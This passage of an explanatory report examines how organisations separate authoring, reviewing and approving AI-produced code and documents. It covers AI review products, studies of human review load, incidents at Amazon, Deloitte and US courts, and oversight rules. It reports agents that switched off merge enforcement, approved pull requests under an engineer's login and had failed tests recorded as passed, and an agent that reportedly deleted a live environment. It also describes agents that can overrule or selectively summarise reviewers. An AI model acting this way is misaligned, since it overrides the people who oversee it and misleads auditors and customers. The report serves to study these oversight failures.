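The test can't show that the improvement came from using a model from another family, because GitHub reported no results with a second Sonnet or an Opus as the critic. Any competent critique might have helped by giving the agent another chance to fix its work. GPT-5.4 may also just be the better reviewer, as it may have been in Song's experiment.

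GitHub's examples show that the critic can find serious defects. In one case, the critic found that the agent's new code no longer wrote a database entry that three other files still read. This would have broken part of a website's email confirmation without producing an error message.

Rubber Duck uses a reviewer with a different model family and role from the agent that wrote the code, but that agent keeps control of the review. It usually decides when to request a review, presents its own thinking to the reviewer and decides what to do with the response. It typically skips review for small changes it considers well understood, which may include retry code if it assumes that unique keys make retries safe. If it does request a review, its explanation may persuade the reviewer. If the reviewer still objects, the agent can dismiss the objection, and the engineer normally sees only the agent's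 summary of the critique.

She can avoid part of this problem by requesting a critique herself and asking what happens when the bank's reply is lost. Rubber Duck may still be useful to the agent, especially at the planning stage, when changing course is easy. But the company also needs a reviewer that the agent can't skip or overrule.

### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, writes reports from web pages and a company's own documents. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee who posts as gauravanand announced a feature called Critique in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. One model plans the research and writes a draft, and a second checks the sources, looks for gaps and produces an improved report. According to Microsoft's support page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it.

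Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, each with its own marking criteria. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Microsoft also reports this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The 7.0 points can't be credited to the review, because Perplexity's score came from the paper and the two products differ in much more than whether a second model reviews the draft.

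Microsoft's comparison of Critique with its own single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. All three differences were statistically significant, so adding a second pass by another model improved the reports. But Microsoft didn't report what happens when GPT revises its own draft, so the benefit of using Claude specifically is unknown. The judge was GPT-5.2, which is from the same family as the model that wrote the drafts.

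Claude also rewrites the report, so no other model checks any false claim Claude adds while filling a gap. The user is the only other reviewer, and she sees a finished report that two models have already worked on.

In Council, GPT and Claude separately write full reports on the same question, and another model summarizes where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. According to Microsoft, the user can read both reports as well as the summary. A disagreement gives the user a specific point to check in the sources. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. Microsoft's announcement includes no benchmark results for Council.

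### Cloudflare's review pipeline

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) is the most detailed of the company accounts. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, built the system for its own engineers. When an engineer opens a pull request, the system works through these steps:

1. A program removes files that don't need review, such as lists of library versions and most generated code. It keeps files that change the structure of a database, even if a tool generated them.
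2. The program assigns the change to a risk tier, based on its size and on whether any file name suggests security-related code.
3. A coordinator model starts the reviewers for that tier. Each reviewer works in its own session on one subject, such as security or performance, with instructions on what to report and what to ignore.
4. The reviewers label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.
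5. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings it considers speculative, trivial or false. If it is unsure, it can read the source code.
6. The coordinator approves the change, withdraws an earlier approval or blocks the merge. A single critical finding is enough to block, but a single warning usually isn't.

If a person comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the reviewers found. When an engineer pushes new code, the system reviews the change again with access to its earlier findings.

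| Tier | Changes covered | Agents | Reviews in 30 days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in at most 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in at most 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-related file | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, for a total of about $156,000 for the month. The reviewers produced about 1.2 findings per review, a number the company kept low so that engineers would read them.

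Cloudflare writes that the system flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy" but gives no figures for misses or false alarms. It emphasizes that engineers used "break glass" to override the system on only 0.6% of pull requests. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many the system blocked. If it blocked 10% of them, 0.6% would be a low override rate, but if it blocked only 1%, engineers may have overridden more than half of the blocks. Engineers can also dismiss a finding more easily by replying "won't fix", which the system treats as resolving it.

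Cloudflare's published counts also contain small inconsistencies. It reports 159,103 findings in total, but the counts for individual reviewers add up to 145,207. Those counts leave out the general reviewer for trivial changes, which may account for the difference. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts the code quality reviewer's share was 8.6%.

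Such a pipeline could miss the fault in the retry code in several ways. If the faulty change is ten lines long and its file names don't suggest security, it gets one general reviewer, because the system judges risk mainly by size. A larger change gets the specialists, but the security reviewer is instructed to ignore "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions", and a lost reply from the bank could seem to be such a precondition. If another reviewer reports the double payment, the coordinator may still drop the finding as speculative. The coordinator also receives the author's description, and the reviewers read a context file taken from the coordinator's prompt, so the agent's argument about unique keys would probably reach all of them.

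A company could fix much of this by adding payment code to the list of files that always get a full review, and by keeping the findings that the coordinator drops so that someone can check a sample. Cloudflare uses Claude, GPT and Kimi models but assigns them mainly by task difficulty and cost, so the pipeline's independence comes more from separate roles than from different model families.

Cloudflare doesn't present the system as a replacement for human review. It lists several weaknesses, including faults that depend on the timing of events and changes that affect other systems, and the double payment involves both.

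### Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews of their own agents' code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). So when Anthropic uses Claude to review its code, the author and reviewer are often models from the same family.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that starts a team of agents on each pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, more than ten times Cloudflare's average. Approving changes is still a person's job.

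Before Anthropic introduced the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and now 54% do. The system reports at least one finding on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer defects in the released code, but in one example Anthropic gives, the system flagged a one-line change that looked routine and would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterward that they wouldn't have caught it themselves.

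Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The false alarm rate could be higher, because engineers who ignore a finding don't mark it. Outside research found a much less favorable response to CodeRabbit, another commercial AI reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit review comments and found that developers rejected 56.3%, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest.

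The two figures don't necessarily conflict. CodeRabbit is a different tool, and the study covers only comments that developers responded to. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. They may also reject a correct comment because the problem isn't worth fixing. A company can find out whether rejected comments were wrong or just not worth acting on by recording why engineers close each finding. GitHub now lets engineers choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" when they resolve a comment by Copilot's reviewer.

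OpenAI has gone further in removing people from the process. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers directed OpenAI's Codex agents, which produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests.

The agent reviews its own change, then asks other agents to review it. It revises the code until they all approve it, and often merges the change itself. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Few checks can block a merge, and if a test fails intermittently, the agents often rerun it later instead of holding up the work.

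This is close to the opposite of separation of duties, since the author requests the reviews, answers them and releases the result. The project relies instead on automated checks that reject code that breaks the product's architecture, and on each agent's ability to start its own copy of the product, use it as a person would and read its logs. But Codex also wrote the tests and the custom checks, so any misunderstanding in its code may be repeated in them.

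Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can examine, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces less code. The argument is reasonable for an internal product with hundreds of users, where a fault mostly inconveniences colleagues. It is weaker for payments, where a mistake takes money from customers before anyone corrects it. He gives no defect rate and acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a product's design will stay coherent over several years. Agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and the team spent every Friday cleaning them up until it assigned that work to agents too.

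### Whose approval counts on GitHub

Many companies set GitHub to require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request. If Copilot's agent wrote the change, the approval of the person who asked for it doesn't count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve it. GitHub thus treats the requester as an author of the change.

Since 1 September 2026, Copilot has also been able to approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that each Copilot review includes an opinion on whether the change is ready. By default the opinion has no effect, but administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. They can allow this for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and can limit Copilot's approvals to particular files. If someone pushes new code, GitHub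 dismisses Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

GitHub doesn't state whether Copilot's approval can count toward the required approvals for a change that Copilot's agent wrote. It lets Copilot fully review such changes, and its announcement includes no exception for approvals. If there is no exception, a repository that requires one approval would accept Copilot's approval of the code but not the approval of the engineer who requested it. The writing and reviewing sessions would have different roles, but no second person would have to approve the change.

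An administrator can test this in her own repository by having Copilot write a harmless change and then approve it. Until then, she should leave Copilot's approvals off for files where a mistake would be serious. For spelling corrections in documentation, Copilot's approval may be enough.

### Approvals that an agent submits

Both of GitHub's rules depend on knowing which account belongs to an agent. At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software, agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. The technical lead ran many Claude Code sessions through his account, and they could open, approve and merge pull requests in his name. He describes the result in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of 786 pull requests merged over 12 weeks.

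Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes to its product, it required an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main version of the code, excluding those by automated update tools, met this requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

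Manji found this by comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. After the rule took effect in late September, his account approved 86 pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent. He kept no record of which ones he had made, and GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by Manji.

Manji had designed the process so that an agent reviewed each colleague's change, confirmed that the automated tests had passed on the latest version, and then approved it. These reviews may have been useful, but an auditor who took the approvals as evidence that a second person had examined each change would have been wrong in an unknown number of cases.

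Manji also wrote a program that checks each merge independently of GitHub's settings. It checks whether someone other than the author approved the exact version merged, and whether tests on that version passed before the merge. From 28 September, 24 merges failed this check. In some cases, agents had switched off GitHub's enforcement for a single merge. A script had also recorded failed tests as passed, and one agent took under a minute to merge a series of pull requests through branches that the rule didn't cover. Other companies could run the same check regularly, because it only needs to read GitHub's records.

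Manji studied one small company, and a process there that he designed and took part in. But the weakness doesn't depend on the company's size, because any agent that can use an engineer's login can leave the same record. Manji recommends recording who made a decision separately from which account submitted it, and not giving agents credentials that can change the settings that control them. For the payment service, the agent's own account should therefore be unable to approve changes or edit the approval rule. His two colleagues told him that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code being changed.

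### Human review under a growing load

A company can use a second model to help its reviewers or to replace them, and one company ended up doing both. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in April 2026.

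The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

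The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the remaining changes without it. The company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and an automatic approval. Merging became faster again in 2026, mainly because fewer changes waited for a careful human review.

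A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may approve it without comment. The available measures of quality also didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. After AI-written changes, developers opened more bug fixes and more new features, and both rose by almost the same proportion. Compared with the same author's other work of similar size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, which doesn't suggest that reviewers approved them without careful reading.

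He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they had no data on incidents or undiscovered defects, and an error like the double payment might not lead to a reversal for weeks. Other companies may also see different effects, because this one had generous AI budgets and many new code bases, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public repositories had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI. A person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

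In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The amount of human review may therefore depend more on the project than on who wrote the code, and the earlier figures may not mean that people neglect agents' work. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's work. A company that counts every human comment as oversight would include these instructions.

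Two more studies find little visible discussion before agents' changes are merged. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests (22%) had any review comments, and many of the comments came from bots or merely acknowledged the change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that a reviewer had to ask for changes or edit the code in 15.4% of merged pull requests. In the others, the agent may have done good work, or the person who gave the agent the task may have read the change without leaving a comment.

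Records of comments don't show whether an engineer understood a change or only clicked the button. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development and any release that depends on it stop until they can. The proposal is for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but a smaller version would suit the payment service. An auditor could choose a few approved changes each month and ask the engineer what happens if the bank's reply never arrives.

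## Reports of failed review: Amazon, Deloitte and the courts

At Bashi AI, Manji could compare the approval records with transcripts of what the agents had done. When a review fails at a large organization, outsiders usually have to rely on leaked documents, company statements and letters of apology, which may disagree or leave out who checked the work. But outsiders can still use them to learn how an error got past a control that should have stopped it.

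### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes their account. Engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Service was interrupted for 13 hours.

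AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers running them, with the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve changes like these, but the engineers involved didn't need that approval.

In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization before taking any action unless the user changes that setting.

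Both accounts attribute the incident partly to an engineer having too much access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The accounts disagree mainly over how much the agent's involvement mattered. Amazon called it a coincidence and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

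If the Financial Times's sources are correct, the agent chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, as Amazon says, but might have tried a smaller repair first. An agent may use a dangerous permission the first time it seems to help with a task, even if an engineer with the same login has held that permission for years without using it.

Kiro's default of asking for authorization doesn't solve this, because the engineer who gave Kiro the task also answers the request, so she is approving her own work. She may notice a dangerous command, but no second person has to see it. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked for authorization that day or whether the engineer had turned the requests off.

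The Financial Times's sources also described a second incident, in which they said Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, had played a part. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also made a narrower denial, saying that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

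After the December incident, AWS introduced staff training and began requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer. A colleague who reads the planned commands is a stronger safeguard than one who only confirms that the engineer needs access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all.

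AWS later announced IAM for Agents, which addresses the identity problem. It gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that agents can then work without borrowing an employee's permissions. An agent can therefore have fewer rights than the engineer it works for, but someone still has to decide which rights to withhold, because an agent with its own identity and full access to production could do the same damage.

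AWS also announced Greenlight, a service that draws up rules for agents from a company's processes, its security policies and the agents' past behavior. It enforces the rules outside the environment where the agents run, so the agents can't bypass them. A rule against deleting a live environment could have stopped Kiro even though it had the engineer's role. But a person should check the rules Greenlight proposes, because past behavior may include bad practices that nobody has noticed.

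### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the longest, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages.

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note's description of a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers. The note linked the trend to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". According to *Amazon puts humans further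 back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw both versions.

The reported remedy was a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on all their AI-assisted changes, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, traces the rule to an email from Treadwell.

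Amazon denies that the rule exists, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It repeated the denial in a post on 11 March. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) counts this as Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. According to Amazon's post, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

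Amazon also called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. The first claim is hard to accept, since by Amazon's own account the engineer acted on the tool's bad advice. The second is more useful, because an outdated page can mislead a person with or without AI, and limiting how far one change can spread reduces the harm in either case.

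The incident also shows a weakness in the reported rule. If an engineer asks a tool for advice and then makes the change by hand, it isn't obvious that the change is "AI-assisted". The rule would depend on engineers declaring it, and an engineer in a hurry would have a reason not to. Senior engineers' own changes would apparently need no extra approval. The rule would also have given a small group of people much more work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, as the typical reviewer's load grew, they silently approved more changes and wrote about the same number of comments.

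Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the original report may have misread his email. Other internal documents described a different measure. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the systems included ordering and payments, and Amazon aimed to add "controlled friction" while it built longer-term safeguards.

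The reset reportedly applied to particular systems, regardless of who made a change or whether they used AI. If so, Amazon could add reviews for everyone working on those systems and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. Basing review on the system is also the better design. A payment system needs careful review because mistakes there are costly, and nobody has to work out how much of a change came from a model. But two reviewers who rely on the same outdated wiki may both approve a faulty change.

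Outsiders can't tell how well the reset worked without outage counts from before and after it. In November 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon's engineering job guidelines now give more weight to what engineers achieve for customers than to their use of AI. This change could affect how carefully people work, though it is not an approval rule. An engineer whose employer values heavy AI use has a reason to give AI tasks that she would otherwise do herself.

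In both posts, Amazon attributed the failure to user error without naming anyone responsible for the decision. It also acknowledged wider faults in a role's permissions and in systems that let an error spread. The engineer doing the work may not have been in charge of the permissions or the systems.

### Deloitte's false references

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the government's system for penalizing people on unemployment benefits who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited publications that didn't exist. One was a book supposedly by a law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field. The report also included an invented quotation from a federal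 court judgment.

The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte didn't publicly confirm that the model had invented the references, but language models are known to produce plausible references to works that don't exist. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

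Deloitte's staff were therefore the authors, at least partly with the help of a model. The department was the approver, because it accepted and published the report. It is not publicly known who checked the references, if anyone did. The first person known to have caught the errors was an outsider who happened to know the professor's work. Deloitte refunded part of its fee because of the errors, and the department had to explain why it still relied on the recommendations.

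Rudge also noticed that Deloitte's corrections replaced some single false references with several real ones, and he concluded that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source. A claim may still be true if its author finds support for it afterward, but readers would be misled if they assumed the author learned it from the cited source. Checking that every reference exists would not reveal this. A reviewer would have to open the source and compare what it supports with the claim.

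### A law firm's second review

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, apologized to a US bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained AI-generated errors, including false citations. The firm already required lawyers to complete training before using its AI tools and to verify what the tools produced. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, told the judge in a letter that the firm's AI policy had not been followed and that a second review had also missed the errors. Lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented another party in the case, found the errors.

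On paper, the firm had more separation than Amazon's engineers did in December, with a written policy and a second review before the motion reached the court. But a second reviewer who reads only the motion sees a correctly formatted citation attached to a plausible legal argument. The reviewer is primed, like the nurse who is told the dose first, and may improve the argument without discovering that the case doesn't exist.

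The opposing lawyers had a different role and different evidence. Their client benefited if they found a fault, and to answer the motion they had to look up the cases it relied on. A firm can imitate this by asking a lawyer outside the team to prepare a reply to its own motion. Doing this for every filing would be expensive, but having that lawyer look up each cited case would cost much less.

### Two judges withdraw their orders

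In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions containing errors caused by their staff's use of AI. They explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who released them in October.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. CorMedix's lawyers told him that the opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals wrote in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy, and that his office had released the draft before completing its usual review.

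Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law that restricted diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted wording that wasn't in the law. After the state's lawyers asked him to clarify it, Wingate replaced the order and at first described the problems as clerical errors. In his letter to Grassley, he explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order. His office had entered an early version in the court's public record of the case before the usual checks.

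Neither draft had gone through the review that should have caught its errors. At Sullivan & Cromwell, by contrast, a second review took place and failed. Better reviewers wouldn't have helped the two judges if their offices could still publish a draft that no reviewer had cleared.

Neals put in writing the AI policy he had previously given his staff orally, and described a review process with several levels. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must attach a printed copy of each case cited.

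The printing rule is crude but well designed. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so the clerk will discover an invented citation even without suspecting it. The judge also receives the printed cases with the draft and can check quotations against them. But some of the errors in Wingate's own order concerned the parties and the wording of a state law, which printed cases wouldn't reveal. To catch those, the second clerk would need to compare the draft with the filings and the law itself.

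### How often such failures happen

One incident is enough to show that a control can be bypassed. The Kiro incident showed AWS that an agent with an engineer's permissions could change a live system without a second person's approval. But accounts of failures can't show how often this happens, because successful reviews rarely make the news and many errors remain undiscovered.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contains more than a thousand cases, so the problem extends beyond a few careless lawyers. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain false citations is unknown because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The number of cases in the database also depends on someone noticing the errors, as lawyers involved in the litigation did in the Sullivan & Cromwell case and both judges' cases. An error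 in an uncontested filing, or in a consultant's report that nobody reads closely, is less likely to reach any database.

The same gap affects Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If agents made 40% of a company's changes and played a part in 40% of its outages, their changes would be about as likely as people's to contribute to an outage, even if newspapers reported only the agents' outages. If agents made only 10% of the changes, the same 40% share of outages would suggest a serious problem. Amazon hasn't given the figures for this comparison, and two incidents are too few to settle it.

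In a January 2026 survey by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, 96% of 1,100 developers didn't trust that AI-written code worked correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project, according to TechTarget. The results suggest that many developers skip a check they consider necessary, but they don't show how many defects get through as a result.

### Which check would have caught each error

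These judgments are necessarily speculative, since the public accounts leave out much of what the reviewers saw.

| Error | A second model | A check against the source | A different approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro deletes an environment | Possibly, if it saw the command first and could block it | Little help, because the danger was in the action | Probably, if she had read the planned commands |
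| Engineer follows an outdated wiki | Unlikely if it read the same wiki | Yes, if the source was the live system or current documentation | Only if she knew that the page was out of date |
| Deloitte's false references | Probably, if it could search for them | Yes | Probably, if the department had tested a sample |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations | Probably, if it could search a legal database | Yes | The second review failed |
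| Neals's false quotations | Probably, if it could open the judgments | Yes | Probably, if the judge's usual review had taken place |
| Wingate's wrong parties and wording | Probably, if it had the case file and the law | Yes, but not from printed cases alone | Probably, if the usual checks had taken place |

Access to the sources matters more for catching the false references than which model does the checking. A model from another family may flag an invented case, but without a legal database it may also flag a real but obscure one. A program with no language model can search a database for each case and compare each quotation with the judgment. It would not detect when a real case doesn't support the argument, so someone still has to read the passages that matter most.

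This work is small compared with the damage the failure caused. The original Deloitte report listed about 140 references. At five minutes each, one person could have confirmed in about 12 hours that they existed. The department could have checked just a random sample of 20. If one reference in ten is false, a sample of that size will include at least one false reference about nine times out of ten. A single invented book would have given the department reason to return the report and demand a full check.

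Looking up sources would have done little to prevent the Kiro incident, because the problem was what the agent was able to do. A second model could have helped if Kiro had sent it each command and waited for approval. But if Kiro could choose when to ask, as GitHub's agent usually does with Rubber Duck, it might have treated the deletion as routine and not asked. A second person with the power to refuse is the more direct remedy. That person would have needed to see the word "delete" and know that customers were using the system, since a summary such as "rebuild the environment to fix the fault" might not have worried them.

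The judges' cases show that courts need to control the publication of orders as well as review them better. A court could configure its filing system to let clerks and interns prepare an order but let only the judge release it, and only in the exact version he approved. But if a clerk releases an order using the judge's login, the record will show that the judge approved it even if he hasn't read it, just as GitHub recorded agents' approvals under Manji's name.

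## Written rules: who must decide and who answers for the result

After the failures at Amazon, Deloitte and the courts, people had to work out who should have caught the error. A written rule can settle this in advance by stating which tasks must go to different people, who makes the final decision and who answers for the result.

| Rule | What it separates | Who decides or answers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
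| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | A biometric match and any action based on it | Two people who confirm the match | Law, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A high-risk system's output and a person's judgment of it | Overseers chosen by the organization using the system | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US guidance on model risk | Building a model and challenging it | Objective experts with influence | Guidance only |
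| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Building a system and reviewing it, and at higher impact levels the system's output and the final decision | A senior official, expert reviewers and a human decision-maker | Binding on federal departments |
| Linux kernel policy | Writing a patch with AI and certifying it | The person who submits the patch | Project rule |
| US federal court rules | Drafting a filing and vouching for it | The lawyer who signs | Binding on lawyers |

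### A person in each decision

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's summary, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and be aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

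The developer of a credit-scoring system can therefore provide an override button, but the bank that uses the system decides who may press it. A loan officer who has to justify every override to her manager has little authority to overrule the system, even if she is allowed to press the button.

The Act's strictest human check is for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Article 14(5), as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bars the deployer from acting on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". A natural person is a human being, so an AI model can't be one of the two.

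But the two people's judgments may not be independent. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. Some pairs of faces are also hard for anyone to tell apart, so both people may confirm the same false match. The deployer can at least keep them from influencing each other by having each compare the images before seeing the other's verdict.

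The two-person rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so the rule may not cover many of the cases where a false match could do serious harm.

None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU's 2026 "Omnibus" amendments delayed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

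Regulators will also need a way to tell whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to costly experiments on how effective the overseers are. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has finished her training and has a stop button. To measure how many wrong outputs she catches, someone would have to give her outputs already known to be wrong, as a company can do by planting defects in pull requests.

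Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a department uses an automated system to make or support a decision about a client. Before launch, the department completes a questionnaire that places the project on a scale from level 1, where effects are small, brief and reversible, to level 4, where they are very serious and permanent. Under the 2023 version, a system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2. At levels 3 and 4, the process must include specific points where people can intervene, and "The final decision must be made by a human".

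The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies to a system even when an officer makes the final decision. The system therefore needs the same impact assessment and expert review as one that decides alone. This is sensible, because an officer who nearly always follows the system adds little protection.

California's legislature has voted to stop employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Such a ban achieves little if a manager can comply by approving a list of names the system has picked. It is more useful if the manager must also examine evidence the system didn't produce, such as the employee's account of what happened.

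### Experts who challenge the system

Other rules require a review of the system as a whole, which can reveal a fault that would affect thousands of decisions. US bank supervisors have long recommended such reviews for banks' models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. Here, a "model" is a complex method that produces estimates by applying statistical, economic or financial theory to data.

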